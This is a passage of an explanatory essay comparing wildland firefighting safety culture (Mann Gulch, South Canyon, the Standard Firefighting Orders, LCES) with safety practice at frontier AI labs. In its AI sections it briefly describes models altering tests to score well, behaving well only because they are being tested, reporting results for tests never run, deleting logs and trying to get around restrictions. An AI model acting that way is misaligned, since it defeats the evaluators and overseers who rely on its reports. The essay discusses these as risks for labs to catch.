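# What wildland firefighting organizations teach about safety culture in frontier AI labs

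## What do fire crews and AI labs have in common?

Wildland firefighters control fires in forests, brush and grassland, mostly far from hydrants and paved roads. US fire agencies have studied their own fatal accidents since 1949, when a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, killed 13 men. They have since changed how crews watch for danger, how a crew can refuse an assignment, and how investigators ask about decisions that ended badly.

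A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Like fire crews, its staff do work that could go badly wrong, often to a deadline and without fully understanding what they are handling. Whether any fire-crew practices would help them depends partly on whether those practices helped firefighters, which is disputed. No study appears to have tested a fire-crew practice inside an AI lab, so most direct comparisons between the two are inference.

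### Who fights wildland fires

Most federal firefighters work for one of two departments. The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, has more than 10,000, according to its *People Working in Fire*. The Department of the Interior, which looks after the national parks and much of the western rangeland, employs 5,780 fire staff, according to the *About* page for its new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. That service merges fire programs that Interior's bureaus used to run separately. It launched on 12 January 2026, according to the Interior Department's *History*.

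The Trump administration wants to move the Forest Service's firefighters into the new service too, but lawmakers will not let the plan advance before a study due in February 2027 is complete (Heller, 2026, *Forest Service advances probe of Trump wildfire plan*). A judge has halted a separate reorganization of the Forest Service's headquarters and regional offices, and the government had appealed by late October (ABC News, 2026, *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization*).

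The basic unit on the ground is the handcrew, about 20 people who build fireline: a strip cleared of anything that can burn. Hotshots are the most skilled handcrews and usually get the hardest parts of a fire. The National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) in Boise, Idaho, counts 90 hotshot crews in NIFC's *Crews*, of which 68 belong to the Forest Service and 22 to Interior. A superintendent leads each one. Below the superintendent, under the standards in NWCG's *Crews, PMS 200*, come an assistant, three squad leaders and two senior firefighters, so about a third of the crew has some responsibility for the rest. (The NWCG is the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which sets common standards for the agencies.)

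Engine crews of two to ten people work from trucks that carry water and foam. Helitack crews travel by helicopter and are often the first to reach a fire and assess it. Since 1940, smokejumpers have parachuted to fires that nobody can reach any other way, according to the Smokey Bear fire-prevention campaign.

A shift usually starts with a briefing on the weather, the state of the fire and safety. Then the crew walks in. According to NIFC, a hotshot can carry more than 65 pounds of gear and hike more than four miles in a day, with more than 2,500 feet of climbing. Crews begin their line at an anchor point, which the U.S. Forest Service defines as an area that cannot burn, such as a road or a lake, so that the fire is less likely to get around behind them. Sawyers cut the brush and trees, and the others follow with hand tools and scrape the ground down to bare soil. The crew may burn off the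 vegetation between its line and the fire, or ask for aircraft to drop water. Afterwards, the crew mops up, slowly putting out smoldering roots and stumps.

All this can take more than 14 hours. Under the NWCG (2019) guidelines, supervisors should plan an hour of rest for every two hours of work or travel, and shifts of more than 16 hours should be the exception. No shift should exceed 24 hours, according to NIFC guidance.

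One person, the incident commander, runs each fire. According to the NWCG's list of duties, the commander sets the objectives, approves the action plan and must see that safety measures are adequate. The role is part of the incident command system, a standard structure that grows with the emergency. On the scale in the National Park Service's *Wildland Fire*, a Type 5 incident is the simplest and generally involves fewer than six people. At Type 4, the commander still handles planning, supplies and money alone. A Type 1 commander has a staff for those jobs and a safety officer. Because the titles and duties are the same everywhere, a crew from Oregon can work under a commander they have never met in Georgia and know at once who gives the orders.

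### How a frontier lab makes a model

Each AI lab has its own job titles and approval steps, and outsiders see only part of them, but the stages of the work are much the same across labs.

Building an AI model begins with a training run, the long computation in which the model learns. The model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values. For weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips process a huge amount of text. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the values to make the next prediction slightly better. Engineers watch the prediction error, which should fall fairly smoothly, and restart from a saved copy when hardware fails or the error jumps.

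Those engineers are the first people who could notice trouble, but the error they monitor only measures how well the model predicts text. A falling error gives them very little idea of whether the model could now, say, break into a computer network. To find that out, somebody has to test a saved copy of the model.

More training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Researchers give the model examples of good work. They also set it tasks and reinforce whatever behavior gets a high score, usually from an automatic grader. The model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests its code has to pass. Signs of this appear in the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so researchers read samples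 and use other models to screen the rest.

Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, both during training and after. The lab's own specialists look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at finding security flaws, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving the user. Government institutes and independent testers sometimes get access before release, on terms the company sets. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a bridge or an engine. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that an advanced model may behave well because it is being tested, so a pass can hide the fault the testers are looking for.

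Staff often start using a new model before the public does, to write code or run experiments on the company's own systems. Many employees can then come across odd behavior, but each sees only a small part of it, and most are trying to get work done, not looking for faults. Security staff can search the access logs. People outside the company see nothing at this stage unless someone tells them.

A lab releases a model to customers through an app or through a connection that other companies build into their products. Senior executives generally decide whether to release it, with advice from safety staff whose standing varies by company. The lab usually publishes a document on its tests. Ordinary users, outside researchers and people with bad intentions then explore the model and find things that no evaluation covered. The company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers,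 but only after some people have used it.

At an AI lab, the training engineer, the person who built the grader, the evaluator and the employee who has a strange transcript may each know about only one part of the same problem. Members of a fire crew also miss things, but they are at least on the same hillside and can talk by radio.

Outside checking also seems limited. Navaie examined ten published papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping a capable system's goals and behavior compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack test of its central claim. The study was a small pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, based on its confidence interval. It also covered only research papers, which are one part of a lab's work. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations substantially.

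### Four terms and five principles

*Safety culture* means the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organization treats danger when no rule determines what to do. Scholars have never agreed on one definition, but the sociologist Alissa Cordner, in *External drivers of changes in wildland firefighter safety policies and practices*, finds some common elements: shared meanings that lead people to act safely, policies and structures that reinforce them, and measurable effects on employees' attitudes and on outcomes. Cordner qualified as a firefighter for the research and spent three fire seasons with crews and managers, mostly in one Oregon district.

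Suppose a first-season firefighter radios that the smoke has thickened and she is no longer sure where the edge of the fire is. No manual specifies how much smoke is too much. Her squad leader may thank her and pull people back, or he may tell her to give it ten minutes. Either way, the rest of the crew learns from his response what to do next time. Similarly, a researcher at an AI lab might discover on the evening before a release that the model sometimes reports results for tests it never ran. If no policy makes that a reason for delay, the researcher's response will depend a good deal on what happened to the last person who spoke up.

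A *weak signal* is an early, ambiguous sign of trouble that is easy to explain away at the time. On a fireline, it might be noon humidity a few points below the forecast. In an AI lab, it might be one transcript among thousands in which a model deletes a log file it had no reason to touch. Weak signals are hard to act on because the innocent explanation is usually correct, and a crew that withdrew at every dry gust would not finish its line.

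*Production pressure* is any push, ordered or only felt, to keep working or finish on time that competes with caution. Federal fire policy may now be an example. Scripps News' *Full suppression* (2026) described a return to putting out all new wildfires quickly, after decades of agencies increasingly accepting some fire as a way to manage land. This will push crews onto fires they would otherwise have left alone, though that is an inference, not a finding. Crews can also feel the pressure without any policy, for instance when there are houses below them. At a lab, it may come from an announced launch date or a rumor that a rival will release first.

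A *high-reliability organization* does dangerous work with far fewer disasters than you would expect from its hazards. The usual examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control. A hotshot crew that worked for twenty seasons without a death or serious injury could reasonably be called highly reliable too. So could a lab that ran highly dangerous models for many years without a serious accident, but such models are too new for any lab to have that record.

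Wildland firefighting as a whole is a doubtful example of high reliability. The Forest Service took up research on high-reliability organizations after 1994, when 34 wildland firefighters died, and Cordner counts this among the consequences of the agency's turn toward safety culture. Yet by the figures Cordner cites, the occupation's historic death rate ranks behind only those of fishers, hunters and roofers in the country. Annual deaths have fallen, but entrapments, in which fire cuts firefighters off from escape or safety, show no clear trend. Fire agencies have tried hard to become reliable, but their record does not prove that the effort works.

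Much of what they tried to apply comes from the organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who set out five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected*:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small errors and near misses as news about bigger ones. A crew talks over the tree that came down close to a sawyer, even though it hit nobody. A lab looks into a model's failed attempt to get around a restriction.
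- Reluctance to simplify: people distrust the first explanation that fits, such as "it's only a grass fire" or "the test was badly written".
- Sensitivity to operations: leaders keep track of what is happening at the working end, which may no longer resemble the plan. For a research manager this could mean reading some transcripts as well as the summary scores.
- Commitment to resilience: the organization assumes that some errors will get through and prepares to contain them. Crews pick escape routes before they start. The nearest thing in a lab is probably a way of shutting a model down that staff have actually practiced.
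- Deference to expertise: a decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever their rank. That could be a lookout, or a junior engineer who has read the logs.

Weick and Sutcliffe drew these principles largely from organizations that already had good records, so it is unclear whether adopting them would improve an organization with a poor record.

### Why fire might be a useful teacher

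Writers on AI safety turn to aviation and nuclear power more often than to firefighting. Navaie, for example, cites the design target for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though only as an analogy. AI alignment has no long accident record from which to calculate such a figure, its failure modes are poorly defined, and conditions keep changing. Firefighting does have a long accident record, but in other respects it seems more like AI development than a certified aircraft does, although no one has measured the resemblance.

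Fire agencies also acknowledge that they cannot remove the danger. NIFC's *Safety and Risk Management* (2023) says a hazard-free workplace is not "a reasonable or achievable goal in fire operations", so managers have to decide how much risk to accept. Labs that keep building more capable models have to make a similar choice, which could harm many people who never agreed to it. Navaie argues that a failure rate of one in a thousand, excellent in most AI work, could be intolerable when the failure is catastrophic and irreversible.

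Fire crews and AI labs also share some working conditions. Teams form quickly on a fire, and crews from different agencies may meet for the first time that morning. The young smokejumpers at Mann Gulch did not know their foreman, according to NWCG's *Mann Gulch (Montana)*. A lab can pull people from several groups to finish a training run or prepare a launch, and they may not know whose doubts to take seriously. The hazard also changes while people work. Wind can turn a fire toward a crew that was safe an hour earlier, and a model late in training may be able to do things it could not do when the evaluators planned their tests.

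Fire crews and AI labs both have to act before they know everything. An incident commander has to decide where to build fireline before anyone can be sure what the fire will do, because the fire may grow in the meantime. Similarly, some facts about a new model emerge only after the lab has trained it and people have used it. The similarity is weaker on this point, though, because a lab creates the hazard itself and can stop a training run if it accepts the losses.

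## What happened at Mann Gulch, and why did the crew fall apart?

Mann Gulch is a steep valley that opens onto the Missouri River about 20 miles north of Helena, Montana. On 5 August 1949, a fire there overran 16 men and killed 13 of them. One explanation is that the crew stopped working as a group before the fire reached them. Another is that the fire moved faster than men can climb. Organizational scholars have based a good deal of work on the first explanation, so it matters whether the evidence supports it.

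Much of that evidence comes from Norman Maclean, who taught English at the University of Chicago and had fought forest fires as a teenager. He began collecting documents in 1976, found the two living survivors and walked the slope with them. His book, *Young Men and Fire*, came out in 1992, two years after his death. Maclean went to the Forest Service's fire laboratory in Missoula to work out how fast the fire had moved. Richard Rothermel and Frank Albini were developing mathematical models of fire spread there. The times and speeds below come from Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, unless another source is named. Rothermel calls them "reconstructed estimates" that nobody can verify.

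### The afternoon of 5 August

Lightning had probably started the fire the day before, near the top of the ridge on the south side of the gulch. James Harrison, a fire prevention guard at a nearby campground, spotted it and fought it alone for about four hours. The temperature in Helena reached 97°F. A plane left Missoula at 2:30 p.m. with 16 smokejumpers, one of whom was airsick and stayed on board. The other 15 jumped between 3:50 and 4:10. Heavy turbulence forced the plane to climb before dropping the rest of the cargo, which scattered widely. The radio smashed when it hit the ground.

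Nobody seems to have been very worried. The spotters on the plane thought the crew would have the fire under control by 10:00 the next morning, and smokejumpers called any fire they jumped on a "ten o'clock fire". Robert Sallee, a survivor, told investigators that he "took a look at the fire and decided it wasn't bad".

The crew took until nearly 5:00 to collect the gear. The foreman, Wag Dodge, heard someone shouting near the fire, climbed up to look, and found Harrison. Dodge decided that the ridge was unsafe to attack from and called the thick timber a death trap. His second in command, William Hellman, led the crew along the north side of the gulch toward the river, where they could approach the fire from upwind. Dodge and Harrison ate a quick meal and caught up with them at about 5:40.

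The wind had swung to the south at 3:30 and strengthened, and a ranger at the mouth of the gulch estimated gusts of 40 miles an hour. The men were walking into the wind. About five minutes after Dodge rejoined them, he saw fire ahead. Burning debris had blown across the gulch and started new fires between the crew and the river. He turned everyone around and led them back up the gulch, climbing at an angle toward the ridge.

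### Ten minutes uphill

With no trail to follow, the men crossed loose rock and tall dry grass, still carrying their packs and tools. The hillside had a grade of up to 76 percent toward the ridge, but their slanting route climbed at about 18 percent. David Navon, a former paratrooper, reportedly took a photograph of the fire. The men covered the first 450 yards in about eight minutes, an average of two miles an hour.

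As the men climbed, the trees thinned out. This made things worse, though it may have looked like an improvement. Dry grass burns faster than heavy timber, and with fewer trees in the way, the wind blew harder near the ground. The slope also slowed the men and sped up the fire.

At about 5:53, with the fire 75 to 100 yards behind, Dodge told the crew to drop their heavy tools. They went the next 240 yards at twice their earlier speed. Then Dodge stopped, struck a match and set fire to the grass in front of him. Rothermel told Wildfire Today that he and Maclean could not get the sequence straight until he drew a graph of the men's progress against the fire's. In numbers, it looks like this:

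| Place | Crew arrives | Fire arrives | Crew's speed afterwards (feet per minute) | Fire's speed afterwards (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | 5:45 | 5:50 | 170 | 170–280 |
| Order to drop tools | 5:53 | 5:54 | 360 | 360–610 |
| Dodge's escape fire | 5:55 | 5:55:30 | about 400 | 600–750 |

Dodge wanted to burn off a patch of grass so that the main fire would have no fuel there and the men could lie down in the ashes while it passed. He called to them to join him, but somebody reportedly answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and none of them stayed.

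Most of them kept running along the slope. The slowest got about 100 yards. Four men got as far as 375 yards beyond Dodge, and Rothermel thinks they had probably pulled ahead before Dodge lit his fire. If they had started beside him, they would have had to run uphill at six and a half miles an hour, in heat and smoke, to get that far. Harrison's watch stopped at 5:56. Hellman got over the ridge with terrible burns and died the next day.

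Dodge lay face down in the ashes of his fire. The wind lifted him off the ground three times, and at 6:10 he was able to sit up. Sallee and Walter Rumsey also lived. They had climbed straight up the hill beside Dodge's fire, found a crack in the rock wall just below the ridge, and sheltered in a rockslide on the other side.

All the clock times depend on Harrison's watch. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, notes that another recovered watch read 5:42 and that the ranger's testimony also pointed to an earlier time. In 1951, a member of the Forest Service's inquiry team persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and the ranger to change their testimony about the timing. If the disaster happened earlier, the whole timetable might just shift earlier too, but the doubt is a reason not to rely on differences of a few seconds.

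### Weick's explanation

Karl Weick, whose five principles of high reliability came later, read Maclean's book soon after it was published. He wanted to know why organizations break down, and he thought most of his colleagues were wrong to look for the answer in decisions. He argued that the men in Mann Gulch had a more basic problem, because they no longer knew what was happening and so had no clear question to decide.

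He calls what they had lost sensemaking, the way people work out what is going on while they are acting in it. Weick (2020) quotes a 2005 definition of it as the "ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". It is retrospective because people act first, then look back at what they have done and seen, and settle on a story that fits well enough to carry on with. The story only has to be plausible, so it can be wrong for some time before anything forces them to drop it.

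Weick starts by claiming that the crew was an organization, though barely one. It had three roles. The foreman went in front, chose the route and gave orders. The second in command brought up the rear, repeated the orders and checked that people had understood them. Everyone else dug fireline. The men were more or less strangers, and crew membership kept changing, so these roles were nearly all that connected them.

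The crew also shared the belief that this was a ten o'clock fire. Weick thinks they held on to it even as more and more of what they saw did not fit. The flames looked fierce, but Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat, and Navon was taking pictures. Then Dodge turned them away from the river, where they expected to be safe. He had seen the fire ahead of them, but according to Weick, the others had not.

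Meanwhile, the crew's roles were breaking down. Dodge had sent Hellman to the front, which left nobody at the back to repeat orders and put a man used to carrying out other people's plans in charge of the route. The line stretched out. Dodge later ordered the men to drop their tools, and Weick asks who firefighters are once they are running from a fire without the tools to fight it.

The crew's shared story and its roles depended on each other. A strange order makes sense partly because of who gives it, and a foreman has authority only while people share some idea of what they are doing together. Confusion weakened the roles, and weaker roles gave the men less help in clearing up the confusion. By 5:55, on this account, so little was left of the story or the roles that the one order that could have saved the men sounded insane.

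Weick then adds panic to his explanation, borrowing Freud's idea that fear takes over a group after its ties have broken. He suggests that the survivors support this, since Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and Dodge kept thinking about his crew. But three survivors are very little evidence, and according to Rothermel, another jumper climbed beside Sallee and Rumsey as far as the rock wall and died at the foot of it. Sallee and Rumsey may have lived because they took the shortest way to the ridge and found the gap in the wall.

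### What might have held the crew together

If confusion and weak roles make each other worse, a group needs a way to break the cycle. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* suggests that in a resilient group, confusion makes people pay more attention to one another. They ask who is in charge and what the others can see, and the answers help them understand the situation again. Weick proposes four things that would make this more likely, each related to something that went wrong or right at Mann Gulch.

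*Improvisation* matters when a crew has run out of ordinary options, as this one had. Under pressure, people usually fall back on their oldest habits, and for most of the men that meant running. Dodge instead came up with the escape fire. Nearly all his experience was in timber, where such a fire would burn too slowly to help, and there is no sign that anyone had taught him the technique, but he knew that fire needs fuel. The Forest Service's four guidelines for emergencies at the time (the better-known Standard Firefighting Orders came later) were to start a backfire, get to a ridge top where the fuel is thinner, turn into the fire and work through it, and choose where the fire hits you rather than leave it to chance. Weick thinks that Dodge's idea fits all four "if we stretch a bit". He also argues that crews with more practice in improvising might be readier to accept an improvised order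 from someone else.

In a *virtual role system*, each crew member can mentally take on every role in the crew. After Hellman moved to the front of the line, a man at the back who had imagined himself as second in command could have started repeating the orders without being asked. When Dodge struck his match, a man used to thinking like a foreman might have guessed what the burned patch was for, or thought of another way out.

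Weick's *attitude of wisdom* addresses the expectation the men brought with them. It means knowing things while doubting that this knowledge is complete or still true. Smokejumpers' job was to stop fires while they were small. As Maclean noticed, a crew that does this well learns very little about big fires, so its confidence comes mostly from small ones.

*Respectful interaction* means trusting other people's reports, reporting honestly yourself, and taking your own perceptions seriously. An example came at the very end, after Rumsey had got through the gap in the rock and collapsed into a juniper bush, where he would soon have burned. Sallee stopped beside him and stood there silently until he got up. Weick's example of the opposite is the runway collision at Tenerife, where a copilot suspected that another 747 was in the way but said nothing while his captain began to take off.

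Weick was struck by how little the smokejumpers seem to have talked in three and a half hours. He compares Dodge with airline captains studied by Robert Ginnett. The captains examiners rated excellent team leaders used the time before a flight to turn strangers into a crew. One told his crew that the airline assigned the seats by seniority, "not on the basis of competence", and asked them to speak up if they noticed anything. Weick says Dodge did no such team building and writes of "multiple failures of leadership", though he allows that poor training, the limited understanding of leadership in the 1940s, or a culture of individual work might explain them.

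The Forest Service reprinted the paper in the findings of a workshop on human factors in firefighting. Weick gave a keynote there on the South Canyon fire, which had killed 14 firefighters in Colorado in July 1994. His *South Canyon Revisited* carries over four themes from Mann Gulch: briefings, leadership, tools and wisdom. Others have since applied his framework to later disasters, including an Arizona fire in *Collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020).

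### "Drop your tools"

*Drop your tools* (Weick, 1996) uses Mann Gulch and South Canyon as examples to give ten possible reasons why firefighters keep tools such as chainsaws while running from a fire. For example, they may not hear the order to drop them, may not be told the reason for it, or may not trust the person giving it. Holding a tool gives them a feeling of control. Few have ever practiced throwing one away, and they may not be good at whatever they are supposed to do instead. Dropping a tool can also feel like admitting failure. If nobody else is doing it, they may take that as a reason not to, and they may think a few pounds won't make any difference.

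The tenth reason, identity, has had the most lasting influence. Tools are part of what makes someone a firefighter. Weick later compared several well-known wildfires and argued that holding on to tools had contributed to deaths. He suggested that people who can improvise are better able to keep their sense of identity when their equipment is gone. The 1996 paper was also an allegory addressed to his own profession, in which the heavy tools stood for its favorite theories and methods.

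Separate research supports the general idea that identity affects how people see danger. Scott and Trethewey (2008) found that firefighters emphasized hazards that fitted their preferred picture of themselves and played down vulnerabilities that threatened it. This falls short of showing that anyone died because they held on to a tool.

The men at Mann Gulch did drop their tools, which is a serious problem for Weick's 1996 claim that they died because they would not. According to the official report, as Rothermel cites it, all the tools were inside a circle 100 feet across. Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant at Copenhagen Business School who has spent years checking Weick's sources, makes the same objection in his blog post *hang on to your tools* (2009). Most of the men dropped their tools and still could not outrun the fire. In 1993, Weick had argued that the crew lost its identity because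 it threw its tools away, and it is hard to see how both claims could be true of the same men.

The men carried their tools for eight minutes before Dodge told them to drop them. This is weak evidence for the argument about attachment or identity, because nobody had asked them to drop anything earlier.

### Did the crew really fall apart?

Weick based his paper on Maclean's book and did no fieldwork at Mann Gulch. He lectured on the book in April 1993, published the paper that December, and later called himself an "armchair ethnographer". Working from a book is not a fault in itself, and Maclean's research was unusually thorough, with interviews, archives, site visits and fire models. Because the book was Weick's only source, anyone can check his account against it.

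Basbøll did so in *Multiple Failures of Scholarship*, a chapter of Armstrong and Lightfoot's *The Leading Journal in the Field* (2010). His strongest point is that Maclean's account contradicts Weick's on when the men panicked. Weick's explanation requires the group to break up and the men then to panic before Dodge lights his fire, so that they can't understand what he is doing. Maclean describes the crew as happy while walking toward the river. The survivors denied that anyone had panicked, and Maclean thought this was probably about right. He places the great fear after the men had left Dodge, when they were "suddenly without structure". On this evidence, panic cannot explain why they refused to join him.

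Basbøll also disputes the "stubborn belief" in a ten o'clock fire. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), he points out that the phrase described an attitude smokejumpers took to every fire, not a judgment about this one, and that it matched a Forest Service policy from the 1930s. The crew had also given up on finishing by morning after about an hour in the gulch. Dodge had looked at the fire, disliked what he saw and changed the plan. He headed for the river partly because the men could escape into the water if the wind turned. This looks much like the attitude of wisdom that Weick thought was missing.

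Basbøll seems right about the words but perhaps overestimates how well the crew understood its position. The men no longer expected to be finished by morning, but that doesn't mean they expected danger, and both Sallee and Rumsey said that nobody was worried about safety at 5:40. Basbøll answers that the terrain hid the fire at the moment it turned deadly, so the crew had little to notice. This is fair for the walk down the gulch, but less convincing for the first minutes after they turned around, when there was fire a couple of hundred yards away.

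Maclean did not think more talking would have helped. He wrote that if Socrates had been the foreman, the crew would have burned to death while discussing the matter. That objection applies to any conversation after 5:45, but not to one on the plane or during the hour the men spent picking up their gear. Ginnett's airline captains talked to their crews before takeoff.

A simpler reading is that the crew couldn't have outrun the fire, as the subtitle of Rothermel's report, *A Race That Couldn't Be Won*, suggests. The men sped up on every stretch, but the fire sped up more. No theory of organizations is needed to explain why people on foot couldn't outrun a fire moving at 660 feet a minute. Basbøll largely accepts this and says that no amount of sensemaking could have saved them.

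Rothermel's own figures suggest that this goes slightly too far. If the crew had dropped their tools at the turnaround and moved at the speed they managed later, the first 450 yards would have taken less than four minutes instead of eight. They would have reached the site of the escape fire at around 5:51, more than four minutes ahead of the flames and, by Maclean's estimate, 100 to 140 yards below the rock wall. This arithmetic is rough, and perhaps nobody could have kept up that pace for so long in such heat. Dodge also could not have known how fast the fire would be in the grass. But the race does not look already lost at 5:45, as it was by 5:53. Rothermel suspects that the men went slowly at first because they had not yet understood the danger. That would be a failure of sensemaking in the ordinary sense, without panic or collapse.

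Speed also doesn't fully explain why the men refused to join Dodge. The Forest Service's board of review believed that they would have lived if they had followed him. It had an interest in saying so, and nobody knows whether 16 people could have found enough burned ground in half a minute. Still, Dodge offered one possible way out, and the men who heard about it had a few seconds to decide whether to trust it. They barely knew him, and few people would lie down in front of an approaching fire because a near stranger told them to.

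Weick says little about why the men were strangers. The Forest Service could not afford to keep crews together between fires. It took names from the top of a list, sent out whoever was in camp, and moved them to the bottom when they came back. Maclean thought the risk in that was obvious. In *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015), Basbøll complains that accounts like Weick's find the fault in what happened on the hillside and leave out the people who decided how to staff the crew and what it was there to achieve. It is a good complaint, but the crew list also supports one part of Weick's case, because it explains why the ties between the men were so weak.

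### What an office team can use

Much of the Mann Gulch story does not apply to an office, where nobody is likely to have 30 seconds to live. The claims about panic were doubtful even for the fire. Basbøll observes that this kind of analogy has to describe both firefighting and office work correctly, then match the right parts of each. Weick offered his firefighting lessons to school administrators without basing the comparison on a study of their work. *Sensemaking revisited*, co-written by Robin Holt, raises a related worry that sensemaking has become such a habitual frame that scholars may overlook how people make sense of ordinary working days. What follows is therefore inference.

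The advice about briefings is probably the safest to keep, because it comes from evidence about airline crews and doesn't depend on Weick's account of Mann Gulch. Suppose an AI lab forms a group from four departments to prepare a model for release. Half an hour at the start would be enough to explain who makes which decisions, what each person should watch, and that the most senior person wants to be told about mistakes, including their own.

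The gap behind Hellman is also easy to recognize. When work gets busy, the person who usually checks things often gets pulled into doing them. An engineer who normally reads through the evaluation results might take over the launch schedule because she is good at schedules. The evaluations still run, but for a week or two nobody reads the results closely. The team seems to be working normally, but it has lost the role responsible for noticing when something is wrong.

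Nobody at Mann Gulch had heard of an escape fire before they needed one. Rothermel compares Mann Gulch with the 1985 Butte fire in Idaho, where flames trapped 73 firefighters for one to two hours. Crews had already cleared safety zones larger than football fields, and the firefighters had training, working radios, and fire shelters, which are reflective covers that protect a person from heat and smoke. Their leaders told them when to get under the shelters, and nobody ran. Five went to the hospital, and investigators thought at least 60 would otherwise have died. The comparison with Dodge's small first attack is not quite fair, because the Butte crews belonged to a large operation that had been on the fire for some time. But getting under a shelter is as strange as lying down in hot ashes, and they did it because somebody had explained it beforehand. If a lab's emergency plan includes cutting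 off a model that thousands of customers are using, the staff who would have to do it should learn about that step before an emergency.

Unlike Dodge's crew, an office team has time to talk. It can stop for an hour when people's accounts of a problem no longer match, but nothing forces it to. Even the men at Mann Gulch, who could see fire in front of them, seem to have taken several minutes to grasp what the flames meant. An office team can go on meeting every week for months without noticing that its plan no longer makes sense.

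## How do fire crews notice danger early?

People cutting fireline don't look up much, so they can easily miss a subtle sign of danger. To help, US fire agencies give crews lists to check against what they can see and ask them to plan escape routes before they start. These tools are easy to learn, but it is much harder to get a crew to stop work when they find signs of danger, as a 1994 fire in Colorado showed.

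### The orders, the watch-outs, LCES and trigger points

In 1956, the Inaja fire in southern California killed 11 men, seven of them prison inmates. The Forest Service set up a task force to study its fatal fires and near misses since 1936. In *Rules and Risk in Wildland Firefighting*, an essay she wrote while working on a hotshot crew, Coolidge (2015) says the task force concluded that "men who knew better" had neglected good practices that looked like small details. In 1957, the task force turned those practices into the ten Standard Firefighting Orders.

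The first three orders in the current version are to keep up with conditions and forecasts, know what the fire is doing, and base every action on what it is doing now and will probably do next. Others cover escape routes, lookouts, communications, clear instructions and control of the crew. The last, which came first in the 1994 version, is to fight fire aggressively, "having provided for safety first". Before starting work, and again whenever something changes, a squad leader can run through the list as a set of questions, such as who has the forecast and who is watching the part of the fire the crew can't see.

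The Watch Out Situations came soon afterwards, with 13 at first and five more that the agencies added after other accidents. They describe circumstances in which people have died, such as working without a safe anchor point, napping near the fireline, or getting frequent spot fires (new fires that start where the wind drops burning material) across it. A crew may be in several of these situations at once on a hot, windy afternoon, so a watch-out is a reason to fix something or think again, and only sometimes a reason to leave. Number nine, building fireline downhill with fire below, is especially dangerous because fire usually runs fastest uphill, and the crew's way out is also uphill.

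Paul Gleason, a hotshot superintendent who became a fire scientist, reduced these 28 items to four: lookouts, communications, escape routes and safety zones, or LCES. Cordner recounts that he based them on more than 20 years of studying deaths and near misses, including his own experience at the Dude fire in 1990. The four have to work together. A lookout's warning helps only if the crew can hear it and the slowest person has time to walk the escape route to a safety zone, a place where people can survive the fire. If the crew moves half a mile along a ridge, the lookout may lose sight of it and the safety zone may be too far away, so someone needs to check all four again.

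A trigger point adds a decision made in advance. The crew picks a condition, such as the fire reaching a certain creek or the wind passing a certain speed, and agrees to leave when it happens. For a trigger based on distance, the arithmetic is:

trigger distance = rate of spread × (escape time + safety margin)

Escape time runs from the first warning until the last person is safe. Once the crew has agreed on what will trigger a retreat, nobody should have to persuade the others before they start walking.

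### South Canyon

Lightning started the South Canyon fire on 2 July 1994, on a ridge below Storm King Mountain in western Colorado. The local Bureau of Land Management district had more than 40 new fires and gave this one a low priority, so nobody began fighting it until 5 July. On the afternoon of 6 July, smokejumpers and part of a hotshot crew from Prineville, Oregon, were working on a fireline down the west side of the ridge, through a dense shrub called Gambel oak, with fire below them.

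A dry cold front arrived at about 3:20 p.m. At about 4:00, the fire crossed the drainage at the bottom of the slope. About 15 minutes later, it jumped back across below the crew and climbed 1,190 feet to the ridge in two minutes. Twelve people died near the top of the fireline, two members of a helicopter crew died farther along the ridge, and 35 others survived.

The South Canyon Fire Accident Investigation Team (1994) concluded that firefighters had compromised eight of the ten orders. It commented on each in turn:

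| Order, shortened from the 1994 wording | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Fight fire aggressively but provide for safety first | The tactics overlooked many critical safety factors |
| Act on current and expected fire behavior | The attack continued despite stronger wind and signs of extreme fire |
| Know the weather and get forecasts | Nobody measured the weather on site or asked for a forecast for the site |
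| Make sure people understand instructions | Instructions seemed fairly straightforward |
| Keep up with what the fire is doing | Nobody had a complete picture |
| Stay in communication | Radio communications were good |
| Determine safety zones and escape routes | Most people had no clear instructions about them |
| Post lookouts | Nobody could see the most dangerous part of the fire |
| Keep control | Supervisors were generally in control |
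| Stay alert and calm, and act decisively | People were alert and calm but changed tactics too late |

Only seven of these comments are clearly critical, so it isn't obvious which order was the eighth.

The team also found that people had missed or mishandled 12 of the 18 watch-outs. Five concerned the position of the line: it ran downhill toward fire, had no safe anchor point, had unburned fuel between it and the fire, lay where rolling debris could start fires below, and was hard to escape from. The crew had no clearly identified safety zones, could not see the main fire, and didn't know enough about the hazards or how local fuels would burn in that weather. The day was hot and dry, the wind was rising, and spot fires had crossed the line.

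Tony Petrilli, a smokejumper who survived, went through the same lists in his witness statement and counted 14 watch-outs. He included the one about napping because some of the jumpers were exhausted. He thought the incident commander had not communicated, while the investigators thought communications were good. They agreed on the basics, including the missing lookout and the lack of safety zones.

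### What became of the doubts

Many people had noticed signs of danger. On the evening of 4 July, an aerial observer reported that the area was too steep for crews and had "few if any escape routes". On the morning of 6 July, the jumpers had their parachutes and other gear moved because they thought the whole drainage might burn. Then Don Mackey, the smokejumper in charge, looked at the fire from a helicopter and told them to start building line down the west side. One of them asked where the safety zones were. Mackey said there were none, but that there were some sparse areas lower down.

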